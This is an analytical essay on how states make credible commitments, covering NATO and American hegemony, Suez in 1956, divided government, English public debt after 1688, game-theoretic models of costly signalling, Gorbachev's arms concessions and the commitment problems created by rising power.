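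Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was a dictatorship whose people had no say. In most other member states, voters could remove the governments that had signed the treaty, and over the next decade they mostly kept parties that supported the alliance in office. "Invitation" therefore describes the consent of elected governments fairly well, but it is less apt for the large minorities who voted against them.

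### Suez and Budapest in 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France secretly planned with Israel to take it back by force. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed on 5 November. Britain and France had not consulted the United States, and President Eisenhower was furious.

The pound came under pressure again, and Britain's reserves fell by about $280 million in November alone. Washington refused to help and blocked Britain's access to International Monetary Fund money until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain stopped fighting after two days on the ground and announced its withdrawal in early December. A week later the Fund made about $1.3 billion available.

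At Suez, the United States used its financial power to coerce a close ally, and no institution prevented it. NATO's consultation rules could not stop the pressure, and the treaty's guarantee did not cover Egypt. Suez therefore counts against any claim that European consent had ended American domination. It is weaker evidence against Lundestad, because the Americans used their power to stop a war their allies had started, not to keep those allies in the alliance. Britain and France both stayed in NATO. Britain responded to the crisis by moving closer to Washington, while France became more determined to build its own nuclear weapons.

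In the same week, on 1 November, Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that his country would withdraw from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance formed in 1955. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November, and the new Hungarian authorities later executed Nagy.

The text of the Warsaw Treaty was much like NATO's. It let each member decide what help it considered necessary, allowed members to leave after twenty years, and promised respect for their independence. Hungary was asking to leave before the twenty years were up when the Soviet Union invaded in 1956, but the invasion had little to do with that time limit. The wording of such treaties can reveal little about whether a weaker member is free.

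The Soviet Union did not wait for an invitation to lead Eastern Europe. Its army occupied much of the region at the end of the war, and communist parties used its backing to take control. When the Czechoslovak government accepted an invitation to the Marshall Plan conference in July 1947, Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow, and they reversed the decision within days. Some historians argue that the American offer provoked Stalin to tighten his hold. That may explain his timing, but the Czechoslovak reversal was still not voluntary.

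In his reply to the reviewers in Wohlforth and colleagues, Lundestad says that Soviet rule was largely imposed, while American "rule" was frequently invited. He adds that in many regions American influence lasted longer and went deeper.

### What the Europeans could withhold

The Europeans had things the United States wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. Their territory provided air bases and ports close to the Soviet Union, and the Azores explain much of the American interest in Portugal. Western Europe had skilled workers and some of the world's most important industrial regions, and its armies would have had to do much of the ground fighting in a war. American planners feared what would happen if the Soviet Union gained control of these resources.

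The United States could have tried to take Western Europe by force, but an occupied France would have been far less useful than a willing ally because the troops needed to police Paris could not have defended the Rhine.

Governments could also say no, and several did. Sweden took Marshall aid and stayed out of NATO. Norway joined but told the Soviet Union it would not allow foreign bases on its soil in peacetime. Dobson and Marsh, in *US–Europe 1950–89*, observe that after 1950 the United States could not topple inconvenient West European leaders or decide outcomes through economic aid.

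In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army that the United States strongly supported. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of his country's commitment to Europe if the plan failed, but the Americans stayed and helped bring West Germany into NATO the following year.

The clearest case came in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated command and told the United States to remove its troops from France by April 1967. The US government complained but withdrew them.

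## Open and divided government as a source of credibility

De Gaulle could expel American troops because they were on French soil. But American officials in Washington made most of the decisions that mattered to their allies, who had no vote there. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, argue that the allies could accept this because American hegemony is "penetrated", meaning that people from weaker states can take part in the leading state's political process and influence it.

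Deudney and Ikenberry think liberal states are well suited to co-binding, their name for the mutual constraint that Ikenberry calls security binding, because they already divide and limit power at home. An empire, by contrast, constrains others but leaves itself free. NATO's members planned their forces together and set up international commands, which made it harder for any of them, including the United States, to leave.

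The idea of a penetrated hegemon combines three claims, and each could be true without the others. Open debate lets outsiders read the leader's intentions. Many points of access let allies lobby inside the system. Divided powers make policies slow and difficult to reverse.

### What outsiders learn from open debate

When a government's politicians argue in public, foreigners get evidence about its intentions that its leaders don't fully control. A president can't decide what the opposition says, so an ally who wonders whether he will keep a promise can count the politicians who want him to break it. Deudney and Ikenberry even write that secondary powers "are not subject to surprises".

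In early 1951 the Senate debated for three months whether Truman could send more American divisions to Europe without asking Congress. On 4 April senators approved four more divisions by 69 votes to 21, and asked him to send no others without congressional approval. Allied diplomats could follow the debate in the newspapers and see that support for the deployment was broad, and roughly what its limits were.

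American policy still surprised allies at times. In July 1971 President Nixon announced that he would visit communist China, and Japan's government, which had followed American policy on China for two decades, heard about it only shortly before the broadcast. A month later he stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, again without consulting the allies. He had prepared both decisions in private with a handful of advisers, and allies can learn little about such decisions from open debate.

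Debate also does not stop an insincere president from sounding sincere, as Posner and Vermeule point out in *The Credible Executive* (2007). They are writing about American voters, but foreign governments have the same problem and usually know less. The president's opponents can expose some of the pretence if they have the information and a reason to use it. When both parties are content to exploit a foreign country, its diplomats may learn this from the debate, but it is unlikely to reassure them.

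### How allies lobby inside the hegemon

An ally that can read a government's intentions still needs access to change them. Power in Washington is spread so widely among agencies, committees and members of Congress that a foreign government rebuffed by one office can try another. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that the lack of a strong central authority over US foreign policy, which some realists had criticised, is what allowed allies to take part.

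For example, Japan's corporate representatives had extensive access to American policy-making, especially on trade, while Americans had no comparable access in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry think this imbalance helped compensate Japan for being the junior ally. Their source is Pat Choate's *Agents of Influence*, a book that accuses Japan of manipulating American politics. The hegemon's own citizens can see access that reassures an ally as a loss of self-government, which limits how much access they will tolerate.

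Corporate lobbying on trade is also weak evidence of how much allies influence decisions about war and weapons. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen looked for that influence in *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), and one of his cases is the nuclear test ban of 1963. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had pressed for a ban since the late 1950s. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and President Kennedy wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for American atmospheric tests. Macmillan agreed, and urged Kennedy to try again for an agreement with Moscow. When the talks stalled, he wrote to Kennedy again in March 1963, and the next month they sent a joint proposal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In July British, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

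Risse-Kappen argues that the British helped keep the test ban alive by working with Americans who already wanted one. This is reasonable evidence of influence, but Kennedy favoured a ban, so Macmillan did not have to change Kennedy's mind. Britain could also withhold the use of Christmas Island, so it is hard to tell how much of Macmillan's influence came from his access to the American government.

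Britain fared worse over Skybolt, an American missile. It had cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and was relying on Skybolt to keep its nuclear force usable. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and poor test results, which caused a political crisis in London. Macmillan met Kennedy in the Bahamas that December and secured a promise of Polaris missiles for British submarines. His access had not prevented the cancellation, but it helped him get a replacement within weeks.

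### When several bodies must agree

A veto point is an office or chamber that can block a change of policy. If the president, the Senate and the House must all agree before the United States can raise a tariff, a promise to keep the tariff low will survive a change of mind by any one of them, even if no foreigner is watching or lobbying.

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues that legislatures make international agreements more credible, though diplomats often regard them as a nuisance. When a legislature takes part in making an agreement, its members raise their objections early and have less reason to obstruct the agreement later, so other states can trust it more. Denmark fits this argument, since its parliament instructs ministers before they negotiate in the European Union, and the country has had one of the better records of turning European directives into national law.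 Another explanation may be that ministers with a watchful parliament avoid promising what they can't deliver, which is nearly as good for other governments.

Vetoes protect whatever happens if nobody acts. A low tariff stays in force until someone raises it, but Marshall aid needed new money from Congress every year, so a refusal by either chamber could have ended it. Stasavage (2002) makes the same point about public debt in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*. When revenue falls short, the government will default if any one body with a veto refuses both to raise taxes and to cut spending. A veto may also apply to making a commitment but not to ending it. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but presidents have left treaties on their own authority.

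### Parliament and the Crown's debts

The best-known evidence that divided government makes a state's promises more credible comes from English public borrowing. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, but refused to return the principal and made his lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

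Kings had a reason not to cheat their lenders, since doing so made it harder to borrow again. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why this was not enough. A king at war may lose his throne, so he cares much more about money now than about his credit in ten years. In terms of the earlier example of domination and binding, war lowers his δ just when he most needs to borrow.

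In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts, and it could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. North and Weingast also argue that William had to take the threat of removal seriously, because Parliament's side had already removed Charles I and James II.

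Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in January 1693 to 6.3 per cent in April 1697 and 3 per cent by 1731. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have offered so much more money at falling rates unless they had come to trust the government.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, reply that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of war and instability. These rates also moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less. They conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

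North and Weingast's own figures support part of this reply, since the government was paying 8 per cent again in 1698, ten years after the Revolution. But the interest rate is only one sign of trust. Someone who would have refused to lend to James II might have lent to William at 14 per cent, and a rise in debt of this size suggests that many people made similar choices. War had increased the government's need for money, but that alone does not explain why people were willing to lend. The critics are right that borrowing became cheap slowly, but North and Weingast have a good case that the new institutions let the government borrow much more. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, also defends 1688 as a turning point, but bases his case on different reforms.

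A veto protects a promise only if the person who holds it wants the promise kept, so it also mattered who held the vetoes. Most members of Parliament owned land, and a default could have lowered their taxes. Stasavage argues that lenders were often safe anyway because they belonged to the Whig party's coalition, whose members voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. He finds that the government's credibility rose and fell depending on which party was in power. In France, one 1715 plan for limited government was meant to make it easier to repudiate the king's debts.

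### A ruler whose supporters can remove him

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a ruler who collects revenue from an island and occasionally has to fight challengers for it. The ruler needs captains to fight on his side but can pay them only after they win. By then he is safe for a while and would rather keep the money.

Let c be what each battle costs a captain, p the chance that his side wins, λ the average number of challengers a year and r the yearly rate at which everyone discounts the future. A captain will fight only if the ruler promises him a yearly income of at least:

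y = c(r + λ)/p

In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year, c is 5, r is 0.05 and λ is 0.2, or one challenger every five years on average. If the ruler and his rivals each have 30 captains, p is one half and each captain needs 2.5 a year, so the ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. Allowing for the battles he may lose, his position is worth 15/(r + λ − λp), or 100.

Suppose he stops paying. If his captains can only refuse to fight next time, he keeps all 90 a year until a challenger arrives, which is worth 90/(r + λ), or 360, so he would cheat. The captains can foresee this, so none of them will fight for him. If they can depose him the moment he cheats, cheating is worth nothing to him, so he pays.

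Myerson compares rulers by what happens when they cheat a single captain. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, while a ruler with a court has to face them together. The court is "strong" if it can remove him at once.

| Type of ruler | What follows if he cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain stops supporting him | 12 captains |
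| With a weak court | All the captains refuse to fight next time | 16 captains |
| With a strong court | The captains depose him at once | 38 captains |

A ruler is stronger if his captains can depose him, because people are then willing to fight for him. To depose him, the captains must be able to share information and must expect one another to act. Stalin and other tyrants made their followers too suspicious to coordinate. Myerson treats such cases as exceptions because, he argues, the early supporters would not have joined had they known what was coming.

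A strong court makes the ruler less secure. In *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization*, also from 2008, Myerson finds that liberalisation can calm investors who fear that the government will seize their property, but it also increases the ruler's risk of losing power. A weak court is safer for him, but its threat matters only if outsiders challenge him. As challenges become very rare, the force it can support shrinks towards zero. In this model, people can trust a ruler with no likely challengers only if they can remove him themselves.

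Parliament and the captains could both punish a ruler who broke his word. Meng argues similarly in *Accessing the State* that institutions in dictatorships constrain a leader only if they strengthen people who could challenge him. Transparency and access also constrain a leader only if someone can act against him, and the same would be true of any checks inside an AI. A newspaper can report a president's broken promise and a lobbyist can complain about it, but the president loses something only if voters, Congress or an ally then acts.

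Allies have an additional problem, because the court in Myerson's model may not care when the ruler cheats an outsider. The court protects an outsider only if the courtiers see the breach as a reason to distrust the ruler's promises to them. Belgium has no seat in Congress, so divided government in Washington protects an American promise to Belgium only as far as Americans would punish a president for breaking it.

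### The Senate and the League of Nations

Divided government also kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The Republicans won the Senate in November 1918. In March 1919, during the peace talks, more than a third of the incoming Senate signed a statement rejecting the League's covenant as it then stood. They had enough votes to defeat any treaty, so European leaders had clear public warning. Wilson went back to Paris and obtained several changes, including a right to leave the League on two years' notice.

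The League of Nations covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles, signed on 28 June 1919. Article 10 committed members to protect one another's territory from outside aggression. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to attach reservations, including one that denied the United States had any obligation under Article 10 unless Congress approved it in each case. Wilson thought this would destroy the promise and told Democratic senators to vote against it.

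On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with the reservations by 55 votes to 39, and then without them by 53 to 38. When it voted again on 19 March 1920, on a version with reservations, 49 senators voted for the treaty and 35 against, which left it seven votes short of the required two-thirds. Of the 35 opponents, 23 were Democrats, most of them following Wilson's wishes. A majority was willing to join the League on some terms, but no single set of terms could win two-thirds.

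French leaders had already given up their demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany, and in return Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had signed treaties promising to defend France. The Senate never voted on the American treaty. The British promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too.

With Lodge's reservations, the United States would have promised less, but other countries would have had better reason to believe it, because it would have promised only what Congress was prepared to do. Truman's administration took roughly the same approach with the North Atlantic Treaty, which the Senate approved by 82 votes to 13 on 21 July 1949.

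## How costly signals distinguish security-seekers from expansionists

Debates and votes in the Senate helped allies judge what the United States would do. The Soviet Union held no such debates, and even an open government can hide its aims when its main political parties share them. In either case, other states can look at what the government gives up. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because anyone with different intentions would lose too much by doing it.

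Costly signals help other states tell a security-seeker, which wants only to be safe, from an expansionist, which gains from exploiting others even when it is safe. Two security-seekers that can't recognize each other as such may both arm, and each may then read the other's new weapons as proof of hostility. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In his 2000 article "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd worked out how states might escape it.

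### How much trust cooperation requires

In Kydd's game, two states simultaneously decide whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating might mean pulling troops back from a shared border, and defecting might mean leaving them there. Each state gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T and the other gets S.

A security-seeker has R greater than T, because it would rather share a quiet border than have the only army on it. An expansionist has T greater than R, so in a single round it defects whatever it expects the other to do. Let p be the probability, in a security-seeker's eyes, that the other state is a security-seeker too and will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. The security-seeker cooperates if:

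p ≥ (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

Here the state loses P − S by trusting an expansionist and R − T by defecting against a partner that cooperates. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the state must be at least 2/3 sure that its partner will cooperate.

Now suppose the border runs close to the capital and a surprise attack would be ruinous, so S = −6. The threshold rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. Two security-seekers that each put the chance at 0.8 would cooperate in the first case and arm in the second, though neither has become more aggressive.

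Each state must also expect the other to trust it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe how fear can spread when striking first brings an advantage. A few hawks would attack regardless. The security-seekers who would lose least by attacking do so to pre-empt the hawks. This makes an attack more likely, so others with more to lose attack too. Under some assumptions everyone ends up attacking, though everyone would have preferred peace to that war. Costly signals can help, but Baliga and Sjöström find that in general only a binding peace treaty removes the danger.

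### A trial with smaller stakes

Kydd adds an earlier round with lower stakes. Its payoffs are those of the main round multiplied by α, so α = 0.5 halves the stakes. Each state sees what the other did in the earlier round before it chooses again.

Suppose an expansionist gets 4 from exploiting its partner and 3 from mutual cooperation, the reverse of a security-seeker's payoffs, while P and S stay at 2 and 0. Suppose also that p is 0.4, too low for cooperation in a single round. If security-seekers cooperate in the trial and expansionists don't, two security-seekers will recognise each other and cooperate in the main round. With α at 0.7, each type can compare its options:

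- A security-seeker that cooperates in the trial expects 1.12 from it and 2.8 from the main round, or 3.92 in all. If it defects, it expects 1.68 from the trial and only 2 afterwards, or 3.68.
- An expansionist that pretends to be a security-seeker expects 0.84 from the trial and 2.8 from exploiting any trust it wins, or 3.64. If it defects at once, it expects 1.96 and then 2, or 3.96.

Each type does better by acting in character, so the trial reveals which is which. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. For it to hold, the trial must be cheap enough that a security-seeker will take the risk:

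α ≤ p(R − P)/((1 − p)(P − S) − p(R − T))

It must also be expensive enough that an expansionist won't pretend. If the expansionist gets E from exploiting and M from mutual cooperation, this requires:

α ≥ p(E − P)/(p(E − M) + (1 − p)(P − S))

At a p of 0.4, the trial distinguishes the two types if its stakes are between 50 and 100 per cent of the main stakes. If its stakes are higher, security-seekers refuse the risk and both types defect. If they are lower, expansionists have a reason to pretend to be security-seekers, and in equilibrium some do, so cooperation in the trial is only partly informative. The upper limit disappears once p passes the threshold for a single round.

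When both types act the same way, the result is a pooling equilibrium, and nobody learns which type a state is. Pooling can also happen among states that trust each other a good deal. If p is already above 0.67 and the trial is small, expansionists also cooperate in the trial and wait for the main round.

The next table shows which trials separate the types at lower levels of trust, and what happens when exploitation hurts more.

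| Initial trust (p) | Trial stakes that work when S = 0 | Trial stakes that work when S = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 to 100% of the main stakes | 15.4 to 18.2% |
| 0.2 | 22 to 29% | 6.1 to 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 10.5 to 11.8% | 2.7 to 2.8% |

Kydd concludes that security-seekers can always find a signal of the right size, however little they trust each other at the start. The table supports this, but the range of workable signals becomes very narrow when initial trust is low. A government would have to measure its rival's trust and the value of a tank division to a fraction of a per cent to choose a signal within that range, and no government can do that.

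His conclusion also depends on how much an expansionist stands to gain. If exploiting its partner were worth 6 instead of 4, no trial would work at a trust of 0.2 with S = 0, because the expansionist would pretend whenever the stakes were below 36 per cent and a security-seeker would refuse whenever they were above 29 per cent. In Kydd's article, reassurance depends on trustworthy states being more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. These signals can fail just before an extreme rise in power because a state that expects one has much more to gain by waiting.

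Unlike a vulnerable state, a hegemon loses little when a weak partner cheats it, which makes its good intentions harder to prove. Suppose the hegemon loses only 0.2 from being exploited, instead of 2. At a trust of 0.4, an expansionist hegemon would keep pretending until its losses from the trial exceeded 1.5 times the main stakes. A troop cut that would be risky for Denmark therefore proves little when the United States makes it. To show that it is a security-seeker, a hegemon has to give up something an expansionist would badly miss, such as the freedom to act alone. A binding institution can serve as a signal because it limits that freedom.

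### People playing the game

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They paid 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, to play the model's game repeatedly with random partners. In the main round, a security-seeker earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting its partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if exploited. Expansionists earned $1 for exploiting their partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. The experimenters told each player the chance that the partner was a security-seeker (a third, a half or two-thirds). They also varied the stakes of the trial round from 0.2 to 2 times those of the main round.

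Higher stakes made cooperation a better sign that a player was a security-seeker. Security-seekers made up less than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the trial at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also trusted a partner more after the partner had cooperated at higher stakes. Pairs of security-seekers reached mutual cooperation most often at middling stakes, as Kydd expected.

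The model predicted that such pairs would always cooperate in the main round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but they cooperated much less often than that. Across all levels of trust, the best rate was just over 40 per cent, and even the most favourable combination produced only 54 per cent. Low initial trust did lasting harm, although in theory smaller stakes should have made up for it.

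Some of the failure came from excessive suspicion. When security-seekers should have cooperated in the trial, they defected 43 per cent of the time. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, defecting earned them 65 cents on average, compared with 91 cents for cooperating. Players who defected when they should have cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

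Governments may do better because a foreign ministry has more information and more time to think than a student in a laboratory. But they also risk far more than a dollar, which could make them more cautious. The experiment is good evidence that costly signals change minds, but it gives little support to Kydd's claim that they can always change them enough. Many players took the risk and gained by it, which also counts against offensive realism, the school of thought that says states must always assume the worst about each other.

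### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A state sinks costs when it spends money upfront that it can't recover, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges things so that it will suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that these two kinds of cost differ in when the state incurs them and in whether they depend on its later conduct. Two other combinations are therefore possible. A state incurs instalment costs in the future whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs now but can offset them later by keeping its word. The examples below show how a state might use each kind to reassure a neighbour.

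| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the price depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | It scraps tanks that still work |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | It makes a public pledge that would lose it allies if broken |
| Instalment | Later | No | It signs a contract to fund foreign inspectors for ten years |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | It converts an arms factory to make tractors, and recovers the money only if the factory keeps making them |

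Many real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek points out that when the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, the construction is a sunk cost, and the years of guarding and maintaining the weapons are instalment costs.

He tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. The threat's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. However, the participants were judging threats, and a promise of restraint may work differently.

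Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives reasons to think that leaders have fewer ways to tie their hands when promising restraint than when threatening force. A state that ties its hands is penalized only if it breaks its word, so a president who really means to fight loses nothing by staking his reputation on a threat. But voters who would punish him for backing down before an enemy may forgive him for breaking a promise of restraint to one. Allies could punish him instead, but only if he needs them and they could plausibly leave.

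Most reassuring acts therefore require sacrifices from honest states too. Those states hesitate to go beyond small gestures, which an expansionist can copy to blend in. Yoder notes that joining an institution may also suit a state that hopes to change it from within, so a state reveals more by paying to build or support one. But even a well-meaning state may leave that expense to a hegemon willing to bear it.

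### What weapons can reveal

Charles Glaser argued in "Realists as Optimists" (1994) that a state's arms policy can show its motives. A security-seeker can buy fortifications and anti-tank weapons, agree to limits on its forces, or keep smaller forces than it could afford. An expansionist would be less willing to make these choices, because they would leave it less able to conquer its neighbours. Glaser thought a self-interested state might make itself safer by competing less, if its restraint reassured its rivals.

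The argument works best when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which they often can't. For example, a fighter plane that protects a city can also escort bombers.

The relative cost of offensive and defensive weapons also matters. If defensive weapons do more for the money, a security-seeking state loses nothing by choosing them, but Yoder observes that many expansionists would choose them too, so the choice reveals little. If offensive weapons do more for the money, a purely defensive force reveals more about a state's aims but leaves it less secure. Third parties complicate the decision further, because a state may need the same forces against them. The Soviet Union, for example, could not disband a division to reassure West Germany and still send it to the Chinese border.

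### Gorbachev's concessions of 1987 and 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and announced a halt to nuclear tests that summer. American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda, partly because they believed the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Even an expansionist could have halted tests without giving up much.

Gorbachev later made larger concessions. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any agreement on medium-range missiles must also limit the American missile defence programme. In December he and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. Kydd treats the treaty as the first important costly signal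 of the period. The risk was limited because both sides kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988. On 7 December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, roughly a tenth, within two years, and he asked for nothing in return. Soviet forces in Europe would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. Assault troops and river-crossing units would also leave.

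An army needs tanks and river-crossing units to advance suddenly into West Germany, so these cuts fit Glaser's argument closely. They also left the Soviet Union well defended. A NATO count published that November put the Warsaw Pact's tanks in Europe at about 51,500 and NATO's at about 16,400, so even after losing 10,000, the Pact would have had more than twice as many as NATO. Gorbachev's concession was therefore close to Kydd's middle range, because it would hamper an attacker but his own country could survive if the West took advantage of it.

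Western officials disagreed about what this meant. Reagan said in Red Square in May 1988 that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said in November that the Cold War was over. Douglas MacEachin, who headed Soviet analysis at the CIA, told senators in December that if his office had predicted the United Nations announcement a week earlier, people would have called it crazy.

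The next administration was warier. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev seemed interested in making trouble within the Western alliance. Bush ordered a policy review that took months. Many of the remaining doubts faded only late that year, when Soviet troops stayed in their barracks while communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. An expansionist state that was only waiting for a better time to attack would hardly have given up the territory it planned to attack from.

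Economic need could also explain the troop cuts. Gorbachev needed money for civilian industry, and an expansionist state short of money might also have reduced its army for a few years. The cuts are therefore weaker evidence of his motives, but economic need explains much less well why he let his allies go.

Gorbachev's domestic decisions also helped reassure the West. In December 1986, a year before the missile treaty, he released Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, from internal exile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. Freeing a dissident gave the West evidence about the kind of government Gorbachev wanted, and it carried little military risk because no foreign army could exploit it.

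### Mimicry, misreading and changing motives

An expansionist can imitate a security-seeker for as long as it benefits from doing so. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the American-led order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation kept trade open and gave others no reason to contain it. Its cooperation was therefore weak evidence of how it would act once it was stronger.

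Kydd's answer to mimicry is to raise the stakes until an expansionist would lose more by pretending than it would gain. In his model, this works if the partners raise the stakes while an expansionist still has enough to lose. Other formal work, some of it by Yoder and Haynes, finds that reassurance is harder while power is shifting but still possible in theory.

Honest signals can also fail because the other side doesn't believe them. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* draws on social psychology to argue that distrustful policy-makers dismiss an opponent's cooperative proposals, and so miss agreements both sides would have liked. It recommends either a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith at limited risk, or unilateral concessions. Gorbachev used both, and his experience supports the advice, but it also shows that the process can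 be slow. Scowcroft was still doubtful more than a year after the INF Treaty.

A concession may also be hard to interpret because it concerns only one issue. Someone in Washington who watched Soviet troops leave Afghanistan could reasonably have concluded that Moscow was tired of that war but was no less interested in Europe. The withdrawal looked more significant once cuts in Europe followed. Several concessions on unrelated issues are harder to dismiss than one, because an expansionist would have to sacrifice something on each issue.

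Kydd's model gives each state a fixed type, but governments and their leaders change. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI. A president may prove his good intentions and then be replaced by someone with different ones, or his own ambitions may grow as more becomes possible.

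Motives can also change for the better. In *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025), Yoder and Haynes model states whose aims can shift through contact with each other. A security-seeker has an extra reason to cooperate first, because doing so might change its partner's aims, and it may keep cooperating even after a hostile reply. Some supporters of American engagement with China hoped for such a change. But this may fail, and two well-meaning states can still come into conflict in ways that the standard game does not capture.

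Some signals depend less than others on the motives of a leader's successor. A successor can quickly drop a policy of friendship, but replacing the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty would take much longer. Russia took over the treaty after Gorbachev lost office in December 1991, and the United States did not formally accuse it of testing a banned missile until 2014.

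## Why growing power makes promises harder to believe

Gorbachev was giving up power, so Western governments took little risk by waiting to see what he did next. Waiting is riskier when a state is gaining power, because its neighbours will be less able to resist it later. They may then have a reason to attack first, even if they know exactly what it wants. James Fearon made this argument in 1995, and the political scientist Robert Powell developed it in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006).

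### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Suppose a declining state and a rising state share a port that earns 1 unit this year and 1 unit next year. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war this year, and the winner would keep both years' earnings. Next year its chance of winning will be only 0.2, and only that year's earnings will be left to fight over. A war in either year would cost each side 0.2 units, and both states know these figures.

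Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it this year is the full year's earnings, which are 1. Next year, a war would be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state could keep all of that year's earnings without provoking an attack. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, so it attacks now.

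The rising state expects 0.2 from this war. If it could bind itself to pay 0.4 next year, the declining state would do as well from peace as from war, and the rising state would keep 0.6. Any binding promise between 0.4 and 0.8 would leave neither side worse off than fighting. But the declining state will have no way to collect next year, and both sides can foresee that.

Better information would not prevent this war, because neither state is mistaken about anything. A smaller shift in power would prevent it.

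| Declining state's chance of winning next year | What it can count on next year | Most that peace can be worth | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Peace would also hold if war were more destructive. If each side lost 0.7 by fighting, attacking now would be worth only 0.9 to the declining state, so it would accept its 1 with no guarantee of getting more later.

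The division also depends on who proposes it. If the declining state had the right to propose next year's division, it could claim 0.4, because the rising state would get only 0.6 by fighting. A rule that gave the weaker state this right could replace the promise, provided the stronger state couldn't abolish the rule.

### Why strong states' demands often fail

A weak state faces a similar problem when a strong one demands something and promises to stop there. Political scientists call a demand backed by force a compellent threat. States usually make such threats against much weaker opponents, who often refuse. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes these refusals to the damage that giving in does to the weak state's reputation, since a state that yields once may face further demands. The strong state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser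 argues that the stronger a state is, the more likely it is to underestimate the damage and offer too little.

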